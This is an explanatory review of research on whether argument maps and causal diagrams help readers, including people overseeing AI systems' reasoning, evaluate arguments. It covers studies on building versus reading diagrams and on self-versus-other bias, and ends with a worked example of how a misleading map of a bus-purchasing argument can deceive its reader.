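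The researchers also collected the maps and texts before giving the tests. An overseer checking an AI system's reasoning would normally still have the map in front of her, so she would have less need to remember it. And better recall of one argument is not a lasting gain in skill.

A more useful test would put an error in the argument, leave the map or prose in front of people, and count how many found the error. The Galway researchers did not do this. Even in their comprehension test, people only had to say which side a claim was on, which they could do without judging whether the claim was true or how much support it gave.

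### Drawing inferences from a diagram

Experiments on causal diagrams come closer to an overseer's situation, because people keep the diagram in view while they answer. The arrows in a causal diagram run from causes to effects, so they mean "affects" instead of "supports", but following a chain of them is similar to following one in an argument map. The councillor follows a chain of support when she rejects a claim near the bottom of a map and traces what else now lacks support.

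Corter, Mason and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams*, gave 172 people from a crowdsourcing website nine statements, such as "H affects C", which linked five variables. Some people saw the statements in a row of text, some in a column, and some as a diagram. They had to list every route by which one variable could affect another, directly or through other variables. Half of the people with a diagram got the whole answer right, compared with 43% of those with a row of text and 24% of those with a column. The diagram group also took about two minutes less on average, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

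Most of the mistakes were omissions. The diagram made little difference to whether people found the direct route, but it raised the share who found the longest one by 17 percentage points. This fits Larkin and Simon's account, because someone using text has to search the list again for each link in the chain.

In a second experiment, Corter and colleagues gave 212 people a more complicated set of links. Between 52% and 62% of people with a diagram got everything right, depending on whether the arrows ran left to right or right to left, compared with 39% and 42% of people with text. This time the diagram's advantage did not rise steadily with the length of the route. In both experiments, more than a quarter of the people given text drew their own diagram, so the true advantage of having one may be larger than these differences.

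These variables were just letters, whereas an argument map is always about something. In the first of the five studies in his thesis, Mason gave some people letters and others a model of how combat affects veterans through injury, stress, smoking and so on. The links had the same structure in both versions. People answered four questions about causes, effects and the routes between them, and these were their average scores out of 4:

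| | Letters | Real-world content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Diagram | 2.64 | 1.54 |

With real-world content, the advantage of the diagram disappeared. A programming error complicates this result because it fixed the order of two similar questions, and many people with the real-world diagram seem to have answered the one about effects as if it were about causes. But when Mason left that question out, the diagram's advantage still depended significantly on the content. He suggests that people may have read the familiar-looking diagram quickly and intuitively, and so missed some of the answers. He did not test that explanation, and his other four studies used only letters, so it is uncertain whether the advantage in tracing connections carries over to arguments about real-world topics such as buses or medicines.

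People also have to know how to read the diagram. In his second study, Mason replaced the arrowheads with the word "affects", written on the line between two variables. The average score dropped from 2.61 to 0.33 out of 4, mostly because people treated each link as running in both directions. The same word in a sentence did not cause this mistake. The mistake became less common but did not disappear when Mason moved the word to the end of the line and admitted only people who had passed a short test on what the links meant. Beginners might misread the arrows on an argument map too, for example by mistaking a supporting claim for a conclusion.

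One question in Mason's fourth study required people to do more than follow arrows. He told 215 people that two variables tended to rise and fall together, and asked them to use the model to explain why. The correct answer was a third variable that affected both. With a diagram, 45% found it, compared with 42% with text, but the difference was not significant. The same people did better with diagrams on the other questions.

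Fewer people mentioned the common cause when one of the two variables also affected the other directly (32%) than when there was no direct link (58%). Mason thinks many people stopped looking once they had one explanation, even though the diagram showed the arrows for both explanations next to each other. An overseer who wants to know what else could explain a patient's symptoms faces a similar problem.

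## What happens when some people build the diagram and others are given it?

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University used causal diagrams rather than argument maps. Students given a correct diagram did best on the problem it described, while those who had practised building diagrams did best on a later problem without one. In experiments with other diagrams, beginners often learned less from building one than from reading one. Pooled results for concept maps seem to favour building, but mostly because of what the researchers compared it with.

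### A correct diagram, a diagramming tool or neither

The Carnegie Mellon team published the experiment in 2007 and a fuller report in 2009. They were planning software to tutor students in deliberating about policy. Equations are the agreed way to write down an algebra problem, but there is no agreed way to write down a policy question, such as what to do about global warming. The team wanted to know whether causal diagrams could be used for this.

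Sixty-three students analysed short policy texts and predicted the effects of different policies. One group had only the text. Another also had a prepared diagram that correctly showed the text's causal claims. The third had the text and a tool for building their own diagram.

A made-up text shows the kind of reasoning involved:

> When bus fares go up, fewer people take the bus and more drive. Car traffic causes most of the town's air pollution. But fares also pay for the evening services, which attract passengers who would otherwise drive.

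A causal diagram of this text might look like this, with a plus sign where two things rise and fall together and a minus sign where one falls as the other rises:

```
Fares --(-)--> Bus passengers --(-)--> Car traffic --(+)--> Air pollution

Fares --(+)--> Evening services --(+)--> Bus passengers
```

Whether cutting fares would reduce air pollution depends on which of two effects is larger, and the text doesn't include that information. Along the top route of the diagram, lower fares mean more passengers, less traffic and cleaner air. Along the bottom route, they mean fewer evening services, so fewer passengers, more traffic and dirtier air. A student with the prepared diagram can see two arrows leaving "Fares" and follow both. Students with only the text or with the diagramming tool have to notice that the text's last sentence makes the answer uncertain, and those with the tool also have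 to show this in their diagram.

After a pretest and some training, each group analysed a new policy text with its own aid. The students with the prepared diagram made significantly more correct inferences than either of the other groups. Everyone then worked on a third policy problem from text alone, without the diagrams or the tool. This time the students who had practised building diagrams made the most correct inferences. They did not draw diagrams on this test, so their advantage seems to have come from something they had learned.

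Prepared diagrams worked better on the first of these tests, which measured success on the problem at hand, but having students build their own worked better on the second, which measured transfer. A teacher's choice between the two methods would therefore depend on which test the teacher considered.

The groups averaged only 21 students, and the evidence for building comes from a single policy problem. It is also unclear which part of building helped. Students with the diagramming tool had to extract causal claims from prose, as the last test required, while students given a prepared diagram could often skip that step. The builders may therefore have benefited more from close reading than from drawing. But practice with prose can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only group also worked from prose and did worse than the builders.

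The result may not apply to argument maps, for two reasons. A student with a correct causal diagram can answer many questions by tracing its arrows, but the arrows on an argument map show only which claims depend on which others. The councillor would still have to decide whether the fuel-cost trial is good evidence about total cost. The students could also safely rely on the diagram they were given, whereas an overseer may be given one that is wrong.

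### Background knowledge

In a second study, the team asked experts and novices to think aloud during the same task to hear where their reasoning went wrong. Background knowledge sometimes interfered with people's interpretation of the diagram. In the bus example, someone who believes that nobody in town cares about ticket prices might say that cutting fares would have no effect on traffic, despite the arrows. That would be a mistake if the task is to say what follows from the text.

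But people also used background knowledge legitimately, to add to what they could infer from the diagram. For example, a resident might point out that some new bus passengers would otherwise have cycled, so traffic would fall less than the diagram implies. The physician who adds a patient's contraindication to an AI system's graph does the same.

Interference of this kind might help explain Mason's finding that diagrams lost their advantage when real-world content replaced letters. People have no prior beliefs about whether H affects C, but they may have strong ones about whether stress leads to smoking. Mason's own explanation, that people read too quickly, could also be true.

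The team concluded that a tutor should have students construct diagrams and should track their initial beliefs and how these changed with the evidence. They suggested that the tutor might show the evidence and the student's overall causal model separately, to make it easier to see whether a student had misread a text or disagreed with it. In *Policy World*, Easterday describes the software that followed as a game for teaching deliberation. It emphasises constructing causal diagrams and includes a tutor that questions students in the Socratic style.

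### Why building can both help and hinder

Colliot and Jamet (2019), in *Asking students to be active learners*, set out two rival predictions about building a diagram. One, the generative hypothesis, is that building improves learning because people have to select the important ideas, organise them into a structure and connect them with what they already know. Someone reading a finished map can skip much of this work.

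According to the cognitive load hypothesis, building a diagram can reduce learning because it takes up some of the limited attention needed to understand the material. A builder has to choose wording, position boxes, draw arrows and operate the software. A beginner also has to remember how the diagram is supposed to work.

Builders also risk reasoning from their own mistakes. If a student misses the sentence about evening services, his diagram will contain only the top route from fares to pollution. It will look complete, and he may confidently conclude that lower fares mean cleaner air. A correct prepared diagram protects him from this mistake and saves him the work of drawing.

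Some of the work of drawing a diagram requires thought about the argument, such as choosing where to put an arrow, but some doesn't, such as lining up the boxes. Even when all the extra effort goes into the material, it doesn't guarantee more learning. O'Day and Karpicke (2021) had students read biology texts and then write down everything they could remember, construct concept maps, or do both, starting with the map. Students who did both spent much more time on the material than those who did only one, but they did no better than those who only practised recall.

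### When builders learned less

Stull and Mayer (2006), in *Three Experimental Comparisons of Learner-generated versus Author-provided Graphic Organizers*, tested the trade-off directly. A graphic organizer arranges words on a page to show how the ideas in a text are related. The researchers randomly assigned students to read a passage with ready-made organizers, to make their own as they read, or to read without organizers. The students then answered questions that required them to apply what they had read.

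In the first experiment, students constructed the organizers themselves, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Stull and Mayer blamed the design of the passage and the students' unfamiliarity with the technique. For the next two experiments, they made the passages easier to work with and had students complete templates instead of starting from nothing. They also gave students more training in the technique. These were the average scores:

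| | Organizers provided | Templates completed by students | Effect size in favour of providing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 7.41 | 5.74 | 0.43 |
| Experiment 3 | 9.18 | 6.03 | 0.83 |

Students who built the diagrams did worse than those who were given them, even though the researchers had made building them easier. Stull and Mayer warn against treating physical activity as a sign of learning.

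Stull and Mayer call their outcome "knowledge transfer", but they asked about the passage that students had just read, whereas the Carnegie Mellon test of transfer used a new text. They found that prepared diagrams helped students learn the material in those diagrams. That leaves open whether completing the templates would have made the students better at reading the next passage.

According to Colliot and Jamet, the students in these two experiments had 18 and 10 templates to complete, which may have been too many for them to form a single picture of the whole text. Colliot and Jamet therefore used one diagram with 21 labels and 21 links. They randomly assigned 81 French psychology undergraduates to read a 1,500-word illustrated document about human memory in one of four ways: on its own, beside a finished diagram, while building a diagram from scratch, or while filling in the boxes of a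 diagram whose structure was already in place. Nobody could consult the document or diagram during the test.

| | Document only | Finished diagram | Built from scratch | Filled in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ideas (out of 12) | 7.09 | 9.63 | 6.30 | 9.19 |
| How the ideas are related (out of 7) | 5.40 | 6.55 | 5.45 | 6.38 |
| Applying the ideas (out of 6) | 1.73 | 3.60 | 1.78 | 3.17 |
| Minutes spent studying | 18.4 | 22.3 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

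Students who saw the finished diagram scored about twice as high on the application questions as those who built their own, and they spent nearly nine minutes less studying. For these questions, students had to identify, for example, which kind of memory and which part of the brain a patient's injury had affected. Students who built their own diagram did no better on any part of the test than students who only read the document.

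Ninety per cent of the builders included all 21 main ideas and 85% reproduced the structure correctly, so bad diagrams do not explain this result. A builder can evidently produce an accurate diagram without learning much from it. Builders also rated the material as harder to learn from than students given the finished diagram did. Both findings fit the cognitive load hypothesis.

Filling in the boxes removed most of the disadvantage. Students who did this took longer than students given the finished diagram, but their scores did not differ significantly on any part of the test. Other results for this intermediate task are mixed. Stull and Mayer's students did worse when they completed templates, while Colliot and Jamet cite a 2014 experiment by Ponce and Mayer in which students who filled in an organizer remembered more than those given a finished one. Dwyer's partial-map experiment can't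 settle the disagreement because none of his students simply read a finished map.

Colliot and Jamet's builders were beginners who had watched a four-minute video about the editing tool, and they had to build while reading new material. Students who had spent a semester mapping arguments might find the drawing much less distracting. Each group also had only about 20 students. Everyone took the test straight after studying, so the study would have missed any benefit of building that appeared later.

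### What the concept-map averages compare

There is much more research on concept maps, and most of its average effects favour building. A concept map shows ideas in boxes joined by labelled links, such as "ocean acidification" joined to "growth of coral reefs" by the word "slows". The links can express any relationship, so a concept map need not contain an argument. *Studying and Constructing Concept Maps* (Schroeder, Nesbit and colleagues, 2018) combined 142 effect sizes from studies with a total of 11,814 learners. Learning with concept maps had an average effect of 0.58 relative to other ways of learning. The average was 0.72 for creating maps and 0.43 for studying them.

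In 1993, Horton and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a review of 18 classroom studies. The average effect was 0.42 when students made the maps and 0.59 when they studied maps made by teachers. Only three studies contributed to the second figure, so more evidence could easily have changed it. In a 2006 review of 67 effect sizes, Nesbit and Adesope found 0.82 for making maps and 0.37 for studying them.

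Even the averages from the larger reviews do not show that making a map works better than studying one. Each effect size compares people who used maps with people who did something else, and that other activity varied. Suppose students average 60 after a lecture, 65 after reading a text, and 70 after either making a map or studying a prepared one, with a standard deviation of 10. Comparing map-making with lectures gives an effect size of 1.0, while comparing map-studying with texts gives 0.5. Making maps appears twice as effective, although both groups of map users had the same average score.

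Something like this seems to have happened in the real studies. Researchers who had students make maps most often compared them with students who attended a lecture or discussion. Researchers who had students study maps most often compared them with students who read a text. The gap changes a good deal when Schroeder and colleagues separate the results by comparison group:

| What the other students did | Effect of making maps | Effect of studying maps |
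|---|---|---|
| Attended a lecture or discussion | 1.05 | 1.09 (5 comparisons) |
| Used outlines | 0.40 | 0.72 (2 comparisons) |
| Worked with text | 0.48 (they wrote it; 10 comparisons) | 0.29 (they read it; 39 comparisons) |

Making maps and studying them have almost equal effects when compared with lectures, and studying maps has the larger effect when compared with outlines. Neither result is strong, because few of the studies with these comparison groups had students study maps. Making maps has the larger effect in the last row, but the comparison groups in that row did different things. The students who made maps outperformed students who were also producing something. That is a demanding comparison, so the result is some evidence in favour of making maps.

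In studies lasting less than a week, making maps had an average effect of 0.40, slightly below the overall average for studying them. The average was 0.95 in studies lasting one to four weeks and 0.72 in longer ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that as students get used to making maps, they can pay less attention to the format and more to the content. That would help explain why Colliot and Jamet's beginners did poorly despite these averages. But the long and short studies may have differed in other ways, including their comparison groups.

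Pooled research on outlines also gives some support to building. According to Matuschak's notes on a 2023 analysis by Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, making an outline while reading improved scores by 0.59 on both memory and comprehension tests, compared with not being asked to outline. Outlines provided by an instructor helped memory just as much but comprehension only about half as much. An outline takes less work to lay out than a diagram, so building one may offer more of the benefit for less effort. However, Colliot and Jamet report that in another of their experiments, students who made an outline learned less than students who were given one.

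Most of this research tested what students had learned about the map's subject, such as biology, so the averages are only indirect evidence of how well people judge arguments, with or without a map.

### Learning to build before learning to read

Practice in building diagrams might also make people better at reading prepared ones. Lenski, Elsner and Großschedl (2022) tested this in *Comparing Construction and Study of Concept Maps* with 167 junior high school students in biology. Some students trained in constructing maps, others trained in studying them, and a control group got only a brief introduction. Students from each group then learned new material by either constructing a map or studying a finished one.

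Students trained to build concept maps learned more, even when they then studied finished maps. So at least in biology, students could use their practice at building maps when they later read them. Perhaps the training had taught them what the boxes and links were for. Mason found that people can badly misread a diagram if they don't understand its links. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed before the training. Learning from a correct map is also easier than finding a mistake in a faulty one. Lenski and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had directly compared constructing concept maps with studying them, despite decades of research on both.

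More recent studies have tried to keep the useful effort of building a map while reducing the burden. In *From learner-built to expert concept maps* (Khudhur, Furtado and colleagues, 2026), students used software to reassemble an expert's map from its separate boxes and links. One group stopped after building their own version. The other group saw where their maps differed from the expert's and corrected them until they matched. The group that made corrections improved significantly more in reading comprehension and was still ahead two weeks later.

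Correcting the map took extra time, but students who spent longer on the task did not tend to improve more. The benefit may therefore have come from finding and fixing mistakes, which would address the danger of students reasoning from their own faulty diagrams. Melbourne students similarly compared their argument maps with model answers. Khudhur and colleagues recognised that students might copy the expert's map without thinking, but the lasting improvement suggests that many did more than copy. Everyone in the experiment built a map first, so it can't show whether students would have learned as much from the expert's map alone.

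Some of the work that software can take over may help students learn. Khudhur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which software arranged the pieces of a map automatically, which reduced students' cognitive load but also how much they learned in the long term. By contrast, in a 2015 experiment they also cite, students who assembled a map from ready-made pieces initially understood the text as well as students who wrote their own boxes, and scored higher two weeks later. Writing the boxes may be less valuable than working out how the ideas fit together.

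What students do with a map after making it also seems to matter. *Learning with concept maps*, from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarises a study in which students who built maps individually and then discussed them with others learned the most, particularly as measured by later recall. Their discussions contained more reasoned justification than those of students who completed or reordered maps made by someone else. This may be because building a map gave each student a position to defend. Since these students also discussed their maps, their gains can't be attributed to building alone.

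*Effects of Different Concept Mapping Activities on Learning Performance*, a conference poster presented in April 2026, offers the strongest recent hint that drawing is unnecessary. The researchers had learners explain an expert's map, fill in a partial one, or construct one from a list of concepts. Learners who restated the expert's map in their own words became better at applying the material and put more mental effort into understanding it. They had to work out what each link meant but didn't have to arrange any boxes. However, a poster is weak evidence, and learners can restate a correct map without questioning whether its links are true.

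## Are people stricter with another person's argument than with their own?

People reject many of their own arguments when they think somebody else wrote them. This suggests that an overseer who receives a finished map has an advantage over its author, since she has no reason to defend the argument. But she may also be more likely than the author to overestimate how well she understands it. People often think they understand something until they have to explain it, and she can read a whole map without explaining any of it.

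### Judging one's own argument without knowing it

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five short logic problems online. Each problem left a premise unstated, as the bus letter does. For each one, people chose one of five answers and explained their choice.

The researchers then showed participants the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant. Participants could change their own answers. The researchers had written most of these arguments, but one was the participant's own.

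Suppose Anna had chosen answer 2. She would then read that she had chosen answer 5, and that someone else had chosen answer 2 for the reasons Anna herself had written. Answer 5 would be the right answer if answer 2 was wrong, and the most common wrong answer if answer 2 was right. If Anna kept answer 5, the researchers counted her as rejecting her own argument.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a step in which they gave a quick answer to each problem before writing an argument for it. They could change the answer as they wrote.

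| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Of those who had not noticed, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| – when their original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| – when their original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

Writing an argument did not help people identify their wrong answers. Among people in the second experiment who missed the switch, 20% of those whose first answer was wrong changed it while writing, compared with 24% of those whose first answer was right. They rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones only when they thought the argument was someone else's, but they also rejected about four in ten of their arguments for right answers.

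The improvement is smaller than it looks. In the first experiment, the share of these people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%, but by then they were choosing between one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would have got about half of them right.

People can also keep an answer without finding a flaw in the argument against it. Someone who ignored the argument and stayed with whatever answer the researchers attributed to them would look strict. That can't explain why people rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones. But the people who rejected arguments for wrong answers had just seen the right answer presented as their own, and they may have kept it because it looked right.

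*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the experiments, raises another doubt. The analysis leaves out everyone who said they had noticed the switch, and those people tended to do better on the problems. The rest may not have been paying much attention. However, in the first experiment, only about a third of the people who claimed to have noticed could identify the altered problem, so the excluded group probably included some who hadn't noticed either.

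Some of the others may have partly recognised their own words. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had 50 people choose between pairs of AI-written texts and then switched some of their choices. Some people who reported no switch still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which predicts this difference. According to the theory, people reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to accept other people's arguments. Someone making an argument can save effort by starting with a weak one, because the other person will point out what needs fixing. The listener has to be more careful, since accepting a bad argument could mean accepting something false.

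In the bus example, the resident can leave the price of the buses out of the letter and deal with it if anyone asks. This works well enough in a conversation, but less well when someone maps their own argument alone, because nobody else is there to ask about the price.

One objection to the theory is that people also reason alone, for example to plan a journey or work out why a car won't start. Mercier and Sperber can answer that arguing is the main function of reasoning, not its only use. They would also expect solitary reasoning to be biased, and *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory for educators, cites experimental evidence that it is.

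Another reply, which matters more for overseers, is that readers are biased too. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* lists several studies in which people rated everyday arguments more highly when they agreed with the conclusions. Trouche and colleagues accept this, and think people check an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whether or not they wrote the argument.

Their experiments can't separate disagreement from authorship, because the switch changed both. Anna believed both that somebody else had written the argument and that she had chosen a different answer. To separate the two, researchers could tell her that another person had written her argument but correctly remind her that she had chosen answer 2. If she then accepted it as readily as before, disagreement would be the better explanation.

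So a councillor who already wants electric buses may be nearly as lenient with the map as the resident who wrote the letter. An overseer who has reached the same answer as an AI system might be too lenient with its reasoning for the same reason.

Readers might also judge an argument by who made it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a person's status affects how much effort others put into understanding their reasons, but not how they judge those reasons once they have made the effort. They report a test in which people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and trust did not seem to affect their evaluations. A reader who makes little effort could still miss a flaw she would have recognised with more.

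### Familiarity and bias towards one's own side

Writers can miss mistakes even when they have no conclusion to defend. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, had people spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, the writers looked for errors such as "student like" in place of "student life". They found fewer in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other people.

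But people found more errors in somebody else's essay when they had first read an error-free version of it than when the essay was unfamiliar. Daneman and Stainton repeated the study with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading. They concluded that writers probably proofread their own text badly because they know it extremely well, not because there is anything special about having written it.

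If that also applies to maps, an author could catch more mistakes by putting the map away for a while, and a reader might catch more if she already knew the text it was based on. Both suggestions are speculative, because a wrong word is much easier to spot than a bad inference.

Time away may do less to reduce the bias towards one's own side. Trouche and colleagues cite a large body of research in which people who were asked to justify their views mostly found reasons in favour of them, and many offered no genuine evidence. The resident could return to a map after two weeks, correct its wording, and still want the town to buy the buses.

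This bias is a particular problem for people who map their own arguments, because nobody else supplies the objections. A more committed supporter of electric buses might have left the depot out of the map.

### What people discover when they have to explain

Readers may fail to notice what they don't understand. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil called one version of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question about each mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

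People rated their understanding lower after writing explanations. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found this illusion of understanding in children, and in experts as well as novices.

A reader of the bus map could have a similar experience. She sees an arrow from the fuel-cost trial to the claim that electric buses cost less over ten years, and the step seems to make sense. If she had to explain it, she might realise that she also needed to know what the buses cost to buy and maintain.

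Explaining may not reliably lead people to the particular gap, though. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. In their second experiment, they added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom. These were the average falls on a seven-point scale:

| | Fall in rated understanding |
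|---|---|
| The device they explained | 0.36 |
| The five devices they did not explain | 0.44 |
| All six devices, after copying a description | 0.19 |

Explaining one device made people less confident about the others too. In a third experiment, this also happened across unrelated topics, such as zippers and snow. People who explained nothing also lowered their ratings, but by less. So some of the drop in ratings comes from rating the same thing twice, and some seems to be a general loss of confidence. The councillor might try to explain the bus map and become less sure of the whole argument without realising that the price of the buses was missing.

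*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a different explanation for the high initial ratings, which is that people asked how something works may think about how to use it. But in their last two experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people they meant a step-by-step causal explanation, and the ratings still fell. People might similarly mistake being able to follow a map's arrows for being able to justify them.

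Giving reasons is also different from explaining a mechanism. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013), some people explained how policies such as a flat tax would work, while others listed reasons for their positions. People's ratings of their own understanding fell less among those who listed reasons, and the small fall came mainly from people who couldn't think of any.

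Fernbach and colleagues also found that people's positions became more moderate after they explained a policy. The entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* in FORRT's online record of replications lists two later attempts to repeat the study and classes both as failures. In the first, people still rated their understanding of the policies lower after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. The failed replications therefore cast more doubt on the change in attitudes than on the illusion of understanding.

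If mapping one's own argument is like listing reasons, it may expose few gaps. The resident could add several more reasons for electric buses without asking whether any was enough. But a map also requires adding co-premises and deciding where each arrow goes, which is closer to giving a step-by-step explanation. Fisher and Keil (2013), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, provide some evidence that arguing can expose overconfidence. They compared the ratings people gave before and after arguing for their own position, and concluded that people overestimate how well they can justify their views. People overestimated more when they cared more about the issue.

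These studies all measured how well people think they understand something or can defend it. A person who becomes less confident may look harder for errors, but the studies did not count the errors people found.

### Building a map of someone else's argument

The case for the reader and the case for the builder are compatible because they concern different things. Authorship is about whose argument it is. Building is about who works out its structure and makes the map. The bus example gives four combinations:

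| | The resident's own argument | Somebody else's argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Builds the map** | The resident maps their own case for electric buses | A student maps the resident's letter |
| **Receives the map** | The resident checks a friend's map of the letter | The councillor evaluates a prepared map |

Trouche and colleagues' experiments and the proofreading study suggest that people judge an argument more strictly when it isn't theirs, which is the difference between the columns. Disagreement or familiarity may account for much of this, though. The research on explanation is relevant to the difference between the rows, because it shows what changes when people have to produce an explanation instead of just rating their understanding. Nobody in these studies built or read an argument map, so the evidence for both comparisons is indirect.

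The student mapping the letter may get both advantages, because they have no argument of their own to defend but still have to decide what supports what. Twardy was in this position when he mapped Hume's argument and discovered he had never understood its structure. The Carnegie Mellon students who did best on the later problem had also practised on other people's texts.

That makes mapping another person's text the most promising of the four for finding flaws, but students could still miss some. A student who agrees with the letter may judge it less strictly. The mapping rules also require the student to supply any premise the argument needs, which could make a weak argument look stronger than it is. And once the student has written box B, part of the map is their own work, so they may be less inclined to question it.

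These possibilities are hard to assess from studies that mostly used short pieces of prose. Trouche and colleagues' participants worked on five small problems with definite right answers, in a session of about ten minutes. The bus argument has no definite right answer, and its most serious weakness could be an objection that nobody has written down. With a map of fifty claims, a reader would also have to stay strict for much longer and choose which arrows to examine.

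## How can a polished map mislead its reader?

A tidy, easy-to-follow map can still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion. Some faults are visible on the map, but readers will notice most of them only if they check the source or already know something about the subject. The closest test of a misleading author used short prose explanations written by a language model rather than maps. False explanations misled people more than false verdicts alone.

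### Six faults in the bus map

Suppose a campaigner gives the councillor this map instead of the sound one:

```
MAIN CLAIM
The town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones this year.

  REASON (A and B together)
    A.  Electric buses cost less over ten years.
          EVIDENCE 1: Electric buses cut fuel costs by 70%.
          EVIDENCE 2: A consultant found large savings on fuel.
          EVIDENCE 3: Passengers find electric buses quieter.
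    B. [The town should buy what costs least over ten years.]
```

The campaigner had read the resident's letter, which mentions the depot. He had also read the report on the next town's trial, which ran two electric buses from June to August and found that they cut fuel costs by 40%. The consultant ran no trial of her own and took her figures from that report.

| Fault | Can the map alone reveal it? | What else would reveal it |
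|---|---|---|
| The saving was 40%, not 70% | No | The trial report |
| The evidence covers only two buses in one summer | No | The trial report |
| Quietness is no evidence of low cost | Yes | Nothing else needed |
| The argument assumes that the town won't have to replace batteries | Partly | Knowledge of electric buses |
| The depot can't charge the buses this year | No | The letter, or knowledge of the depot |
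| Evidence 1 and Evidence 2 come from the same trial | No, unless the boxes name their sources | The consultant's report |

The false figure looks exactly like a true one. It is also at the bottom of the map, where Davies and colleagues say each line of reasoning should end in something readers will accept without further argument. A reader who follows that convention will accept the figure without checking it.

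Evidence 1 would still mislead if its figure were corrected, because the campaigner has turned a summer trial of two buses into a statement about electric buses in general. The councillor could learn from the trial report how many buses there were and when they ran. She would also need to know that the season matters because heating a bus in winter uses power from the battery.

The reader can find the bad arrow just by reading the two boxes it connects. Quietness may be a good reason to buy electric buses, but it has nothing to do with whether they cost less.

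The map helps her somewhat with the batteries. Ten years appears in A but in none of the evidence, so by the Rabbit Rule a premise is missing. But the rule doesn't specify what that premise should be about. She might fill the gap with "the fuel savings will continue for ten years", find that plausible and move on. To see the real problem, she has to know that batteries wear out and cost a lot to replace.

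Nothing on the map suggests that the depot is missing. She would find it at once if she read the letter, where the resident admits the problem. The letter is more informative than the map here because the campaigner left out the one point against his own side.

So the map fully reveals only one of the six faults, the one a deliberate misleader could most easily remove. If the campaigner deleted Evidence 3, the map would look better and still mislead its reader in five ways. She might check every arrow, find nothing absurd, and trust the map more than before.

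### Counting one trial twice

Drawing the trial as two pieces of evidence can make a large difference to how confident the councillor should feel. Suppose she starts out thinking that A is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that the trial's result is three times as likely if A is true as it is if A is false. Learning the result should then triple her odds. (The number three is only for illustration.)

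```
Two independent trials:   1:1  x 3 x 3  =  9:1,  a probability of 9/10, or 90%
One trial drawn twice:    1:1  x 3 x 1  =  3:1,  a probability of 3/4,  or 75%
```

The last number in the second line is 1 because the consultant's summary adds nothing once the councillor knows about the trial. The consultant would have written the same summary whether or not electric buses cost less over ten years.

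If the councillor treats the two boxes as independent, she will think she has a 10% chance of being wrong about A, when the evidence leaves a 25% chance. If the council wanted to be 80% sure before spending the money, the duplicate box would be enough to change its decision. Even though nobody had tested another bus, a third box based on the same trial would raise her odds to 27 to 1, or 96%.

Evidence can also overlap in part. If the consultant had checked a few fuel bills herself, her report might justify raising the odds by half instead of tripling them, which would make them 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Even two separate trials can share a weakness. If both took place in summer, neither would measure winter heating costs, and the second would add less than it seems to.

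All of these cases look the same on the map, with two boxes and two arrows. The councillor can tell them apart only if she knows where each piece of evidence came from.

### Does a diagram look more convincing than it should?

The campaigner's map might also persuade people just by being a diagram. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from a study Tal and Wansink reported in 2014. People read a short description of a new drug, and some also saw a bar chart that added no information. According to Newswise's *Blinded by Non-Science*, a press release about the study, 96.6% of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 67.7% of those who did not. Tal and Wansink thought the chart had made the claim look scientific.

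In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, Dragicevic and Jansen considered a less worrying explanation, that the chart had helped people grasp how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out in one experiment by asking people to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, about half an hour after they had judged it. The chart made no clear difference to their recall. But a person can remember "20%" without understanding it. The test was also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −17 to 30 percentage points for the difference between the groups.

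Dragicevic and Jansen therefore ran four replications with a total of 623 people and a better test of understanding. In one, participants read that the drug cut the share of people who fell ill from 87% to 47%. The researchers asked them to imagine 20 people who would all have fallen ill without the drug, and to estimate how many would still fall ill with it. The right answer is about 11, which is 20 times 47/87.

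Together, the four experiments suggested that the chart improved understanding very slightly. It did not make the drug more convincing, and in some experiments people found the text with a chart less convincing than the text alone. FORRT's *Blinded with science* entry lists these experiments as the only replication of Tal and Wansink's study and classes the replication as failed.

McCabe and Castel had similarly reported that a picture of a brain made scientific claims more persuasive, and other researchers cited their paper dozens of times a year. But Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *The Replication Crisis* reports that when Robert Michael and colleagues first tried to repeat the study, with 197 people, they found no sign of the effect.

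Misleading content may be a bigger danger than pictures. Dragicevic and Jansen cite experiments in which nonsense mathematics made research abstracts seem better and irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying. They also cite a study in which charts persuaded people more than tables did, but its researchers could not tell whether this was due to the look of the charts or the information in them.

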